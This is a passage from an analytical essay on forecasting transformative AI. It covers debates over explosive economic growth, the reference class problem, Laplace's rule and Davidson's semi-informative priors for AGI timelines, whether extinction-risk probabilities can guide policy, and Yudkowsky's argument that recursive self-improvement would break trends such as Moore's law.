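Christiano agreed that the figures for the first 1,500 years AD are too poor to use, since a 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 would remove the apparent speed-up. But he thought a series of separate growth modes needed more justification than continuous acceleration, because it has more adjustable numbers. He argued that people take the idea of separate modes seriously largely because of a folk belief in distinct revolutions, which is no more reliable than the data Garfinkel rejected. And growth clearly accelerated in the centuries after 1500, where the figures are best. He concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from the growth record, but still considered this a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

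Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the exponent was 1, although any value above zero produces an explosion. Roodman also wanted an explicit account of the errors. Any curve fits history if an error term can absorb whatever the curve misses, so testing a curve requires specifying how the errors should behave, usually by assuming that they are independent of one another. If an S-shaped curve predicts almost no growth after 1950 and population keeps climbing, the errors after 1950 will all be positive, which counts against the curve.

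Roodman's own model partly fails this test. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Given the data before each date, output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low at all four dates since 1990. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and accepted that growth may well accelerate in episodes. This brings him somewhat closer to Garfinkel's view of the industrial revolution.

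Garfinkel conceded in turn that he had never said what result would have persuaded him. He then named one, an exponent not significantly below 0.5 in accurate population data from 5000 BC to 1700. He also agreed that the two views differ less about the future than about the past. He thought that if the growth rate has jumped twice in human history, a simple outside view gives better than even odds that it will jump at least once more.

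### What full automation would change

Economists have also modelled AI's effect on growth directly. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. In their first model, AI can do all human work, so people can expand every input by investing in it. Output is then Y = A × K^β, where K is capital, including the computers that do the work, and A is technology. Research spending I improves technology, but with diminishing returns:

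growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

The ratio λ/φ measures how well extra research makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Growth becomes hyperbolic if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy, so β has to exceed 0.68. If copying every factory and every AI worker would double output, β is 1, well above that threshold.

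Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not need any new ideas. They estimate that hardware matching the computation of a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, and each system were as productive as an average American worker, investing about a fifth of output would be enough for growth of 30% a year. Western countries have often saved that much. But the result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker, which they took from a rough estimate of the brain's computation.

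They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for goods and services produced by humans. They thought none of these ruled out explosive growth, but put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. They also warned that the forecast applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

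In the Asterisk debate, Clancy and Besiroglu assumed that AI could do most or all human tasks and asked whether economic growth would then reach ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the probability at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%.

Clancy's main argument used a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over half of the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and progress goes twice as fast. If each year machines take over 1% of the tasks and invention becomes 1% harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. In this model, a century of automation is compatible with steady growth, and growth explodes only if automation speeds up a great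 deal or covers every task.

Besiroglu replied that AI would speed up automation. Earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and took human ingenuity to design, whereas AI developers can automate many tasks at once by spending more on computing power. He thought automation could raise output ten-fold or a hundred-fold even if a quarter of tasks could not be automated. If that increase took place over a few decades, growth would be explosive during that period.

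Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the process. Crops and clinical trials take time, many professions require a licence, and people may prefer human teachers and performers. He did not think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he expected them to add up. As prices fell in the industries that AI fully automated, those industries would shrink as a share of the economy, leaving the slow ones to determine overall growth. This is a good reason to doubt that powerful AI would speed up everything at once, but it is less persuasive as an extrapolation from the last century. Clancy's model shows only that slow automation produces steady growth, and Besiroglu expects fast automation.

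In a survey of economic experts cited in the debate, 20% thought that AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, and 61% were uncertain. All these figures date from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Later progress in AI is evidence about how soon machines might do most human work, but it is much weaker evidence about how far bottlenecks would then hold growth back.

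### Outside views and cautious forecasts

Outside-view forecasts of economic growth depend on how far back the forecaster looks. The past century suggests growth of 2% a year, while Roodman's ten thousand years of history suggest an explosion in growth within decades and Hanson's two million suggest an economy that doubles every few weeks. An outside view can therefore lead to an extreme forecast, although it can seem like the cautious choice because it corrects people's optimism in the planning-fallacy studies.

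Like Clancy, Besiroglu appealed to the historical record, citing the farming and industrial revolutions and the double-digit growth of several East Asian economies. Roodman warned against taking the distinction between inside and outside views too seriously here, since both the hyperbolic curve and Hanson's growth modes are arguably outside views. A forecaster who replaced an inside view of AI with one of these could easily end up with a more dramatic forecast.

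## Which past cases count as similar

Hanson, Roodman and Clancy all forecast from economic history, and they disagreed partly because they started that history at different dates. Other writers have compared AI with failed prophecies, the origin of life and the spread of electricity, and their forecasts differ even more. The outside view requires a reference class, but it includes no rule for choosing one.

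### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and the base rate can differ from one class to the next. An insurer assessing a 20-year-old who owns a sports car and lives in a quiet village could look up the accident rate for young drivers, for sports cars or for villagers, and would find three different rates. One remedy, which a commenter on the LessWrong post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* recommended for such conflicts, is to use only the drivers who fit all three descriptions. But each extra description leaves fewer past cases to count, and a complete description fits only the driver in question.

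The problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define a probability as how often an outcome occurs in a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the main rival accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the subjectivist account, which treats a probability as somebody's degree of belief. If Hájek is right, a forecaster cannot escape the problem by reporting a personal hunch instead of a base rate.

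Insurers can cope with the reference class problem largely because they make so many predictions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, although statistics alone cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check its rates against the accidents that young drivers, villagers and sports-car owners later have, and correct the rates that were wrong. Someone forecasting the arrival of advanced AI has only one case, so they cannot check their forecast this way.

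### The 2005 exchange

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the extropy-chat mailing list in October 2005, three years before their main debate. They were discussing Kahneman and Lovallo's article on inside and outside views. Yudkowsky had written that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. He thought the method needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning each past case is a separate draw from the same unchanging process. He also thought anyone who put a number on the date of AI's arrival, by whatever method, was "plain... screwed".

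Hanson replied that the article set no such condition, and he proposed a class that would include AI because it seems unprecedented. The class would contain every case in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened. Researchers could count how many of the predicted events happened and how long they took to happen. Hanson argued that these figures alone would give a useful estimate of whether and when a new prediction of this kind would come true. A statistical analysis could then account for other features of the predictions.

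Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that a forecaster must not do this. The outside view worked for Kahneman's curriculum team because the reference class was obvious, and the expert could say what had happened when other people tried "pretty much the same thing". A forecaster who looks for a class with an answer already in mind will tend to find one that supports the answer. The same bias affects which cases the forecaster remembers, because there is no published list of "unprecedented" predictions to consult. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson had not chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N.

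He declined to define "obvious". He expected people to use any list of criteria to argue that their own far-fetched class qualified, or that a class they disliked did not.

Replying in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) said that the article itself warned against making too many excuses not to use outside views. He agreed that leaving out cases because of which way they would move the result could introduce bias. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually be a big improvement. His evidence was that simple linear models, which add up a few weighted factors, often predict better than experts' intuition.

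Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the class Hanson proposed. A list of unprecedented predictions that begins with powered flight and the atomic bomb will have a much higher success rate than one that begins with perpetual motion and the Second Coming, and Hanson offered no count. The success of linear models also gives Hanson only limited support, because researchers mostly tested them on repeated judgments with known outcomes, the conditions Yudkowsky was asking for. But requiring an obvious class has a weakness, since even the curriculum expert did not think of using one until Kahneman asked. People who believe their project is unique will not find any class obvious, so they can use the requirement as an excuse not to look for one.

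### The classes offered for AI

Later writers proposed several more classes, with very different implications.

| Reference class | Proposed by | Past cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth transitions | Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | A much faster world economy, with the gains fairly widely shared |
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | taw, a LessWrong user | Failed prophecies, good and evil | Nothing of the kind happens |
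| Changes in what drives the design of complex things | Yudkowsky | The origin of life, the start of human design | A break so large that forecasts of continuity look foolish |
| General-purpose technologies | Narayanan and Kapoor | Electricity, the internet | Large effects that take decades to spread |

According to *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, taw put the success rate of beliefs in a coming new world at 0% and argued that people should therefore dismiss the intelligence explosion out of hand. Whether the rate is zero depends on what counts as a success. The industrial revolution created what a farmer of 1700 would surely have called a new world. It is excluded only if the class requires that somebody prophesied it. In that case the class measures how reliable prophets are and is weak evidence of how often the world changes. The class also could never include a correct prophecy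 of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

Yudkowsky's reference class has only two members, and he picked both because they changed so much. He offered it to show what he could do "if I were to play the game" and did not ask anyone to rely on it.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which find uses throughout the economy. Even after an invention works, businesses need time to find uses for it and reorganise around it, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. This class is better documented than the others, and it fits AI well as long as people and firms have to do the adopting. It would be a poorer guide if AI systems could do most of the reorganising themselves.

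Each of these classes resembles AI in a different respect. AI as a product resembles electricity, and its possible effect on output resembles that of farming or industry. A system that redesigns itself has something in common with the first living things, as do the people who expect such a system with earlier prophets. A forecaster choosing between the classes has to decide which resemblance will determine what happens. That decision depends on beliefs about AI, so using the outside view still requires an argument about how AI works.

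### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours a different conclusion, and neither has grounds to claim it has won. He complained that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that the right comparison was clear. If one AI project races ahead of everyone else, they can compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they can compare that to the invention of agriculture, and if nothing happens, to the apocalypse prophesied in the Book of Daniel.

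The same thing happened in the comments on his essay, over how aliens would treat humanity. Hanson considered earlier contacts between peoples the obvious reference class. A critic asked why the obvious outside view was not a trend in those contacts. They had supposedly become more peaceful as technology advanced, which would imply that very advanced aliens would be very peaceful. The critic added that Hanson seemed to reason this way himself when he argued that AIs would trade with people. Both sides could agree on the cases and still disagree about whether to take an average or extend a trend.

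Yudkowsky's comparison with a barrel of balls implies a test for when to trust an outside view. There should be many past cases, the new case should differ from them no more than they differ from one another, and similar forces should be at work in each. Hanson's growth transitions are too few to pass this test, and so are the two cases in Yudkowsky's own reference class.

Part of Yudkowsky's test compares how much a new case differs from past cases with how much the past cases differ from each other. This part is weaker than it looks, because a class whose members have almost nothing in common passes it easily. Animal brains, farms and factories are so unlike one another that AI may differ from them no more than they differ from each other. The test rules out such a class by also requiring many cases with similar causes, but a forecaster needs some idea of what the causes are to tell whether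 they are similar. The forecaster therefore has to use a little of the inside view before applying the outside view.

Yudkowsky's essay also distinguishes the claim that the next growth mode will resemble the last few from the claim that considering further arguments would make this forecast worse. The second claim is the one that would justify setting aside the details of AI, and the evidence for it comes from the studies of homework and Christmas shopping. Yudkowsky did not think those studies could justify considering only a few facts about hunters, farmers and factories. The essay's title refers to how calling something "the outside view" can signal that the argument is over.

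Hanson protested that he had never tried to end the argument. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually do so, but said that Hanson's June 2008 post had, because it attributed disagreement to a wish to show off inside knowledge. Hanson replied that some kinds of argument tend to be weak, and that saying so does not forbid them. He had meant to warn people against relying too much on inside views, and had no objection to exploring them. Yudkowsky thought this was little better, since people could then discuss his arguments but would lose prestige if they believed them.

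Another commenter mostly sided with Hanson, arguing that it isn't rude to predict that a certain type of evidence will turn out to be poor, and that doing so lets the other side know which arguments might work. This seems right about Hanson's conduct, since he went on debating for years, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about the evidence.

Yudkowsky suggested that each side drop the labels, list the actual events it was using as evidence, and ask how much they reveal about the event in question. He thought that, in those terms, the inference from the invention of agriculture to self-improving AI sounds weak. The suggestion is good because it shows how much evidence each side has, though two people can read the same list and still disagree about how much it reveals.

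### A base rate for something that has never happened

A class with no successes is also hard to use, because a base rate of zero would mean that the event is impossible. Attempts at human flight had a base rate of zero until one succeeded, even though flight was possible all along. Researchers have been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If AGI means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, they have gone about 70 years without success.

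Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this, now known as the rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before calculating the frequency.

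To find the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, a forecaster multiplies together the chances of failing each time. Nearly everything cancels:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). After 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

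The only information about AI that the calculation uses is how long people have been trying to build it. Its result still depends on choices about when the attempt began and what counts as a trial.

| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12.3% |
| A year since 1945, when the first digital computers appeared | 81 | 10 | 10.9% |
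| A year since 2000 | 26 | 10 | 27.0% |
| A year over the last two thousand | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| A day since 1956 | 25,568 | 3,652 | 12.5% |
| A doubling of computing power (illustrative numbers) | 60 | 20 | 24.7% |
| A year of work by one researcher, if the next decade equals all work so far | N | N | About 50% |

Starting the count in 2000 more than doubles the estimated chance of AGI, while treating the whole history of human tool-making as an attempt at AGI makes it tiny. Changing the unit from years to days makes almost no difference, because it rescales the past and the future equally. Measuring effort instead of time matters much more, since far more effort may go into the next ten years than went into any earlier decade. None of these choices is plainly wrong, so the reference class problem remains as a question about what to count.

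### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to make such a calculation defensible. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly report on how much time, research and computing power have gone into AI, along with the news that AGI has not arrived. He wanted to work out what this person should believe, as a starting point that more detailed evidence could change. Hájek and Hanson reviewed Davidson's full report.

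Laplace's rule, applied from 1956 to the start of 2020, gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this was too high, because the rule begins with a 50% chance of success on the first trial. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, people at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop would have had to expect a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If each trial were a day instead of a year, they would have had to expect a 50% chance of AGI on the first day.

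Davidson replaced the rule's fixed assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster has to choose:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success at the very start, before any failures.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then a hundred failures reduce it to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.
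- The start time is the date from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition is a calendar year, or a fixed percentage increase in either the total research done or the computing power used for the largest AI system.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(X + n) on the next trial and m/(X + n + m − 1) over the next m trials. Laplace's rule is the special case in which X is 2. Davidson preferred X = 300 for calendar years, which implies that in 1956 AGI had about an even chance of arriving within 300 years. After 70 years of failure, this value gives a chance of 10/379, or 2.6%, for the next ten years, compared with 12.3% under Laplace's rule.

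The first-trial probability therefore matters more than anything else in the calculation, and Davidson took it from reference classes. He considered ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that had transformed work and society, and the time mathematicians took to settle notable conjectures. He asked what first-trial probability would suit each class and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He admitted that the choice of classes, and of how to relate them to AGI, was highly subjective.

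For AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020, his estimates were:

| Trial definition | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson then combined several versions of the calculation, giving less weight to those that made it surprising that AGI had not yet been developed. He also assigned an initial 10% chance to AGI being impossible. His central estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave a range of 1% to 18% by 2036.

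Davidson's method solves some of the problems with Laplace's rule. A forecaster who changes the unit from years to months can keep the forecast the same by adjusting the first-trial probability to match. An early start time also distorts the forecast less, because Davidson gave ancient years less weight, in proportion to how few people were alive or how little the economy was growing. But forecasters must still choose between time, research and computing power as the measure of effort. In his central estimates, that choice alone moves the chance from 4% to 15%.

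His conclusion that the long failure to build AGI is weak evidence that it is still far away holds under most of these choices. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the near future must have another reason, such as a belief that the problem was always likely to take many centuries.

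A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the approach "useless". The commenter argued that AGI research had no clear first trial, so the probability of success on that trial could not determine the probability for all later ones. Davidson argues in his report that a forecaster can ignore the trials and treat the formula as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. He also found that other formulas would give similar results from similar inputs. This answers the objection about trials, but the inputs are still just as subjective.

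Another weakness Epoch AI lists is that the method ignores how close existing systems are to AGI. In 2022 this seemed to make its near-term forecasts too high, but someone impressed by the systems of 2026 could argue that it makes them too low. Davidson intended his figures as a prior to be revised using such evidence, so neither objection counts against using them as a starting point.

### Whether a probability of catastrophe can guide policy

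Davidson estimated when AGI might arrive. Estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction is harder, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any such estimate. They reasoned that restricting AI development places a heavy burden on some people, and that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Forecasters who want such restrictions must therefore be able to justify their estimates.

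Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can estimate a risk by counting past cases or by deducing it from a reliable theory. Astronomers combine the two for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they know enough about how frequency falls with size to estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor found no such theory and no adequate reference class. Other people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought that none of these provides evidence about whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

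Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that the difficulty of choosing a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no forecast has a uniquely correct one. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next. For car accidents, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to match to past cases. Greece's possible exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor considered extinction from AI far harder still to match.

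A good track record is a poor substitute for a reference class or a theory, because success at forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and ordinary scoring is very bad at detecting exaggerated small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of getting the better score.

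*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning. On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, and new evidence raises or lowers it. A lack of similar cases makes the belief less certain but not meaningless. This point about probability is correct, but it misses most of the essay's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree that people may assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to such forecasts in research or business. They object to using the forecasts to justify restrictions on other people.

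Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about degree is a bigger problem for them. If every forecast depends on a debatable class, governments must already act on some forecasts whose classes are poor, as they do when they prepare for wars. They need to explain how poor a class has to be before officials should ignore the resulting number, but they only rank cases, without giving a clear cutoff. Their later comparison of AI with electricity and the internet has the same problem. That class is reasonable for judging how fast businesses will adopt AI, but by the standard of the earlier essay it provides no evidence about superintelligence either.

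A reader commenting on the essay raised what seems the best objection, that uncertainty "cuts both ways". The essay claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The reader asked how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Leaving AI unrestricted also depends on a judgment about how likely a catastrophe is, even if nobody states it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a defensible political principle for acting under uncertainty, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

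Another reader distrusted the numbers for a different reason. A government needs to know how much a particular law would reduce the risk, and it can't learn this from a single probability of doom. Even if an estimate of 10% were perfectly accurate, a proposed law might lower the risk to 9% or to 1%. For climate change, researchers can compare a policy with a future in which nobody cuts emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

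Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that no known base rate can support choosing 10% over 1%, or 1% over one in ten thousand, and a law that makes sense at only one of those figures has a weak foundation. But officials can also compare policies across the whole range. Similarly, the essay recommends policies that suit many possible levels of risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The first reader asked why these policies should not also have to do some good if the risk is high.

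## Forecasting when the causes themselves change

Yudkowsky had another objection to extrapolating from the past, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the reference class. A trend has causes, and when they change the trend may change too. He made this argument in *The Weak Inside View*, a November 2008 post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. His example was Moore's law, the long-running pattern in which computer chips double in power about every 18 months. The argument has four steps:

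1. A trend holds only as long as its causes stay much the same.
2. People design chips, so the speed of human thought is one of the causes of Moore's law. That speed has stayed the same for as long as anyone has measured the trend.
3. AI could change this cause by putting much faster or better-designed minds to work on the next chips.
4. The old curve is therefore no guide to progress after the change, but a forecaster can still predict that progress will speed up.

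Yudkowsky was willing to forecast from the curve as long as its causes stayed the same. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended it to 2015. He objected to extending it past the point where a thousand dollars buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain, because by then something other than people would presumably be designing the chips. He also noted that a trend can fail without such a change, as the rise in house prices had just done.

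Yudkowsky called this reasoning the weak inside view because it gives a direction but no numbers. Aerospace engineers can do better, since they know the laws governing each part precisely enough to calculate how a new design will perform. He reserved the weak inside view for cases in which the causes have changed, and trusted it only when the considerations were lopsided. He tried to compare it with plain extrapolation but could not think of a historical case in which the two had competed. So the weak inside view has no track record to compare with the outside view's success in the planning-fallacy experiments.

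### The Lucas critique

Economists had already faced a version of this problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) connected his argument to the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. The critique concerned the Phillips curve, the pattern of lower unemployment when inflation was higher. Governments seemed able to increase employment by accepting somewhat higher inflation.

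But the data came from years when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped doing so to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and acted accordingly. The curve shifted, and by the mid-1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. The pattern had depended on people's expectations, which depended on the policy. Lucas concluded that economists who want to predict the effect of a new policy should model what the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists call these the "microfoundations" of a pattern.

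In Yudkowsky's argument, Moore's law is like the Phillips curve, and handing chip design to AI is like the change of policy. The microfoundations would be how hard each chip improvement is to find and how quickly researchers learn from thinking and experimenting.

He also described how Enrico Fermi predicted a break in a trend from its causes. In December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago was slowly pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. Each time they pulled it out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, of twelve inches, Fermi said that this time the count would keep climbing, although anyone going only by the earlier counts would have expected another plateau. The count doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

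Fermi could make this prediction because he understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate when each neutron would produce slightly more than one successor (1.0006 that day). Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understands intelligence this well, and he hoped only to answer cruder questions, such as whether an AI's improvements to itself would die away or build on one another. The story is good evidence that a precise causal model can predict a break that extrapolation would miss, but it doesn't show that a cruder model can. Lucas's example doesn't show this either. It shows that an old pattern can fail after a change of policy, but economists still need a good model to predict what will replace it.

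The Lucas critique is less damaging to Hanson than to someone who simply extends Moore's law, because Hanson expected a break and his record of growth modes includes earlier changes in what drives growth. The critique still applies to his estimate of the size of the next jump, which assumes that a new cause will have about as much effect as the old ones did. Yudkowsky asked why the past transitions had been similar in size and whether the same causes were still at work. In the comments on *The Weak Inside View*, Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. His quoted doubling time of a week to a month might suggest much more confidence than that.

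### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky worked out his main example after a conversation in about 2001 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had extended Moore's law far into the future. Yudkowsky asked why Kurzweil's chart followed the same trend before and after computers became vastly more powerful than brains. Kurzweil answered, on the spot, that superintelligent machines would be what kept the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, because researchers produce the trend and faster researchers should therefore speed it up.

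He then extrapolated just as naively in the other direction. Suppose that chips double in speed every 18 months when people design them, and that the researchers are now software running on the latest chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work take them nine months by the calendar, the doubling after that takes four and a half, and so on:

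18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 36

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years. The continuous version appears in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a December 2008 post. If y is the amount of time the researchers have experienced and t is calendar time, both in suitable units, chip speed is e^y. Since the researchers run at chip speed,

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

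This becomes infinite when t reaches the constant C. With a doubling time of 18 months, that happens after about 26 months instead of 36, because the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling. Kremer and Roodman found the same kind of hyperbolic growth in economic history, but here it comes from changing a cause rather than fitting a curve to the past.

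Yudkowsky did not believe the number. Physics limits how fast a computer can be, and the example assumes that the factories, the robots and the customers all speed up along with the researchers. He expected real self-improvement to involve bottlenecks and sudden windfalls, such as an AI gaining access to far more computers, and he thought feedback would magnify even small irregularities until no formula could describe them. The researchers in the example also become faster without becoming smarter, and he considered greater intelligence the most important change.

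He kept the direction because he thought almost any reasonable model of chip research would predict a speed-up. As an extreme case, he saw no physical obstacle to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, since nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Such a mind would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of the computing pioneer Alan Turing would pass in less than 21 hours. He asked whether anyone would still expect such minds to take 18 months over their next chip.

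### If each chip is harder than the last

One reply is that chips get harder to improve. Engineers make the easy improvements first, so the next generation needs more thought than the last. Kurzweil's answer seemed to imply that the difficulty might rise exactly as fast as the researchers' abilities, which would leave the old trend in place. Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this:

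| Research needed for each new doubling | First four doublings, in months | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last one | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | Infinite speed after 36 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | Infinite speed after 72 months |
| Twice as much | 18, 18, 18, 18 | The old trend continues |
| 2.5 times as much | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | Progress slows down |
| The same, but half of the first 18 months is waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten | 18, 13.5, 11.3, 10.1 | No doubling takes less than 9 months |

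Yudkowsky replied to Kurzweil that the history of chips rules out the third row. If each doubling needed twice as much research as the one before, human engineers would have taken 18 months for the first, 36 for the second and 72 for the third, and nobody would have observed Moore's law. For the third row to hold, the difficulty would have to start rising just when AIs took over the work, and he saw no reason to expect that coincidence.

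This answer assumes that the number of engineers stayed the same, which it didn't. Yudkowsky notes that Intel has spent exponentially more money and researchers' time on each generation of chips. If Intel had doubled its research effort for every doubling in chip power, the record of chip progress would look the same, and a fixed team of AI researchers would only keep up the old pace. But he adds that spending grew more slowly than chip power, citing an observation by Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate, that Intel does not employ 343 million people. This suggests something like the second row, in which progress still speeds up, but more slowly. The evidence favours Yudkowsky's view that progress would speed up, though he gives no figure for how fast Intel's effort grew.

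The last row is a bigger problem for the fear of a sudden takeover. If half of each 18-month cycle consists of building equipment and waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would only halve the doubling time. The qualitative forecast of a speed-up would still be correct, but the change would be modest compared with the one Hanson predicted. The weak inside view is most reliable about the direction of change, but how far one project could get ahead by itself depends on quantities the view leaves out.

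The commenter Tim Tyler objected that the feedback already exists, because engineers use computers to design chips. Yudkowsky suggested testing this by asking how changing the input would affect the output. He guessed that the doubling time of 18 months would have risen to perhaps 19 if Intel's engineers in 2008 had been limited to computers from 1998, and fallen to perhaps 17 if they had received sealed computers from 2018. Computers helped, but something else limited the pace of the work. He compared this to someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest every year. The bond raises that person's income once, whereas reinvesting the interest would make the income grow exponentially. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never worked at Intel and invited correction. The distinction is still useful, because a tool can be used at every stage of research and have little effect on its speed.

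### Tested and untested abstractions

More generally, Hanson objected that a long argument can go wrong at every step if it is built on concepts nobody has measured. People can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has measured how hard it is to improve the chip, or the "optimization power" that Yudkowsky attributed to both engineers and evolution.

In *Setting the Stage*, another post in his collection with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. He traced the gap to the abstractions each of them relied on. His came from the study of economic growth, where many researchers had applied them to many different events, while Yudkowsky had developed his own, which few other people had adopted.

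An abstraction here is a description that leaves out some details to bring out others. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson gave the example of a person judging how hard a hammer is to carry around, who can consider only its volume and mass. Someone judging whether it is safe to hold up in a lightning storm needs to consider its length and conductivity. Its colour and texture are irrelevant to both questions, but they matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. Hanson concluded that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and that an abstraction is good or bad only for a purpose. A comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, apparently also by Hanson, adds that a similarity may look superficial to one person but causal to another who knows different abstractions.

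Yudkowsky replied that volume and mass are not enough even for the hammer. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either but would be a nuisance to carry in a toolkit. People notice this by picturing themselves trying to pack it, so they are using a causal model to check the abstraction. He thought that putting farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category needed the same kind of check. He seems to be right about this, and Hanson's position allows for it, since finding out which features matter for a purpose usually involves asking what they do.

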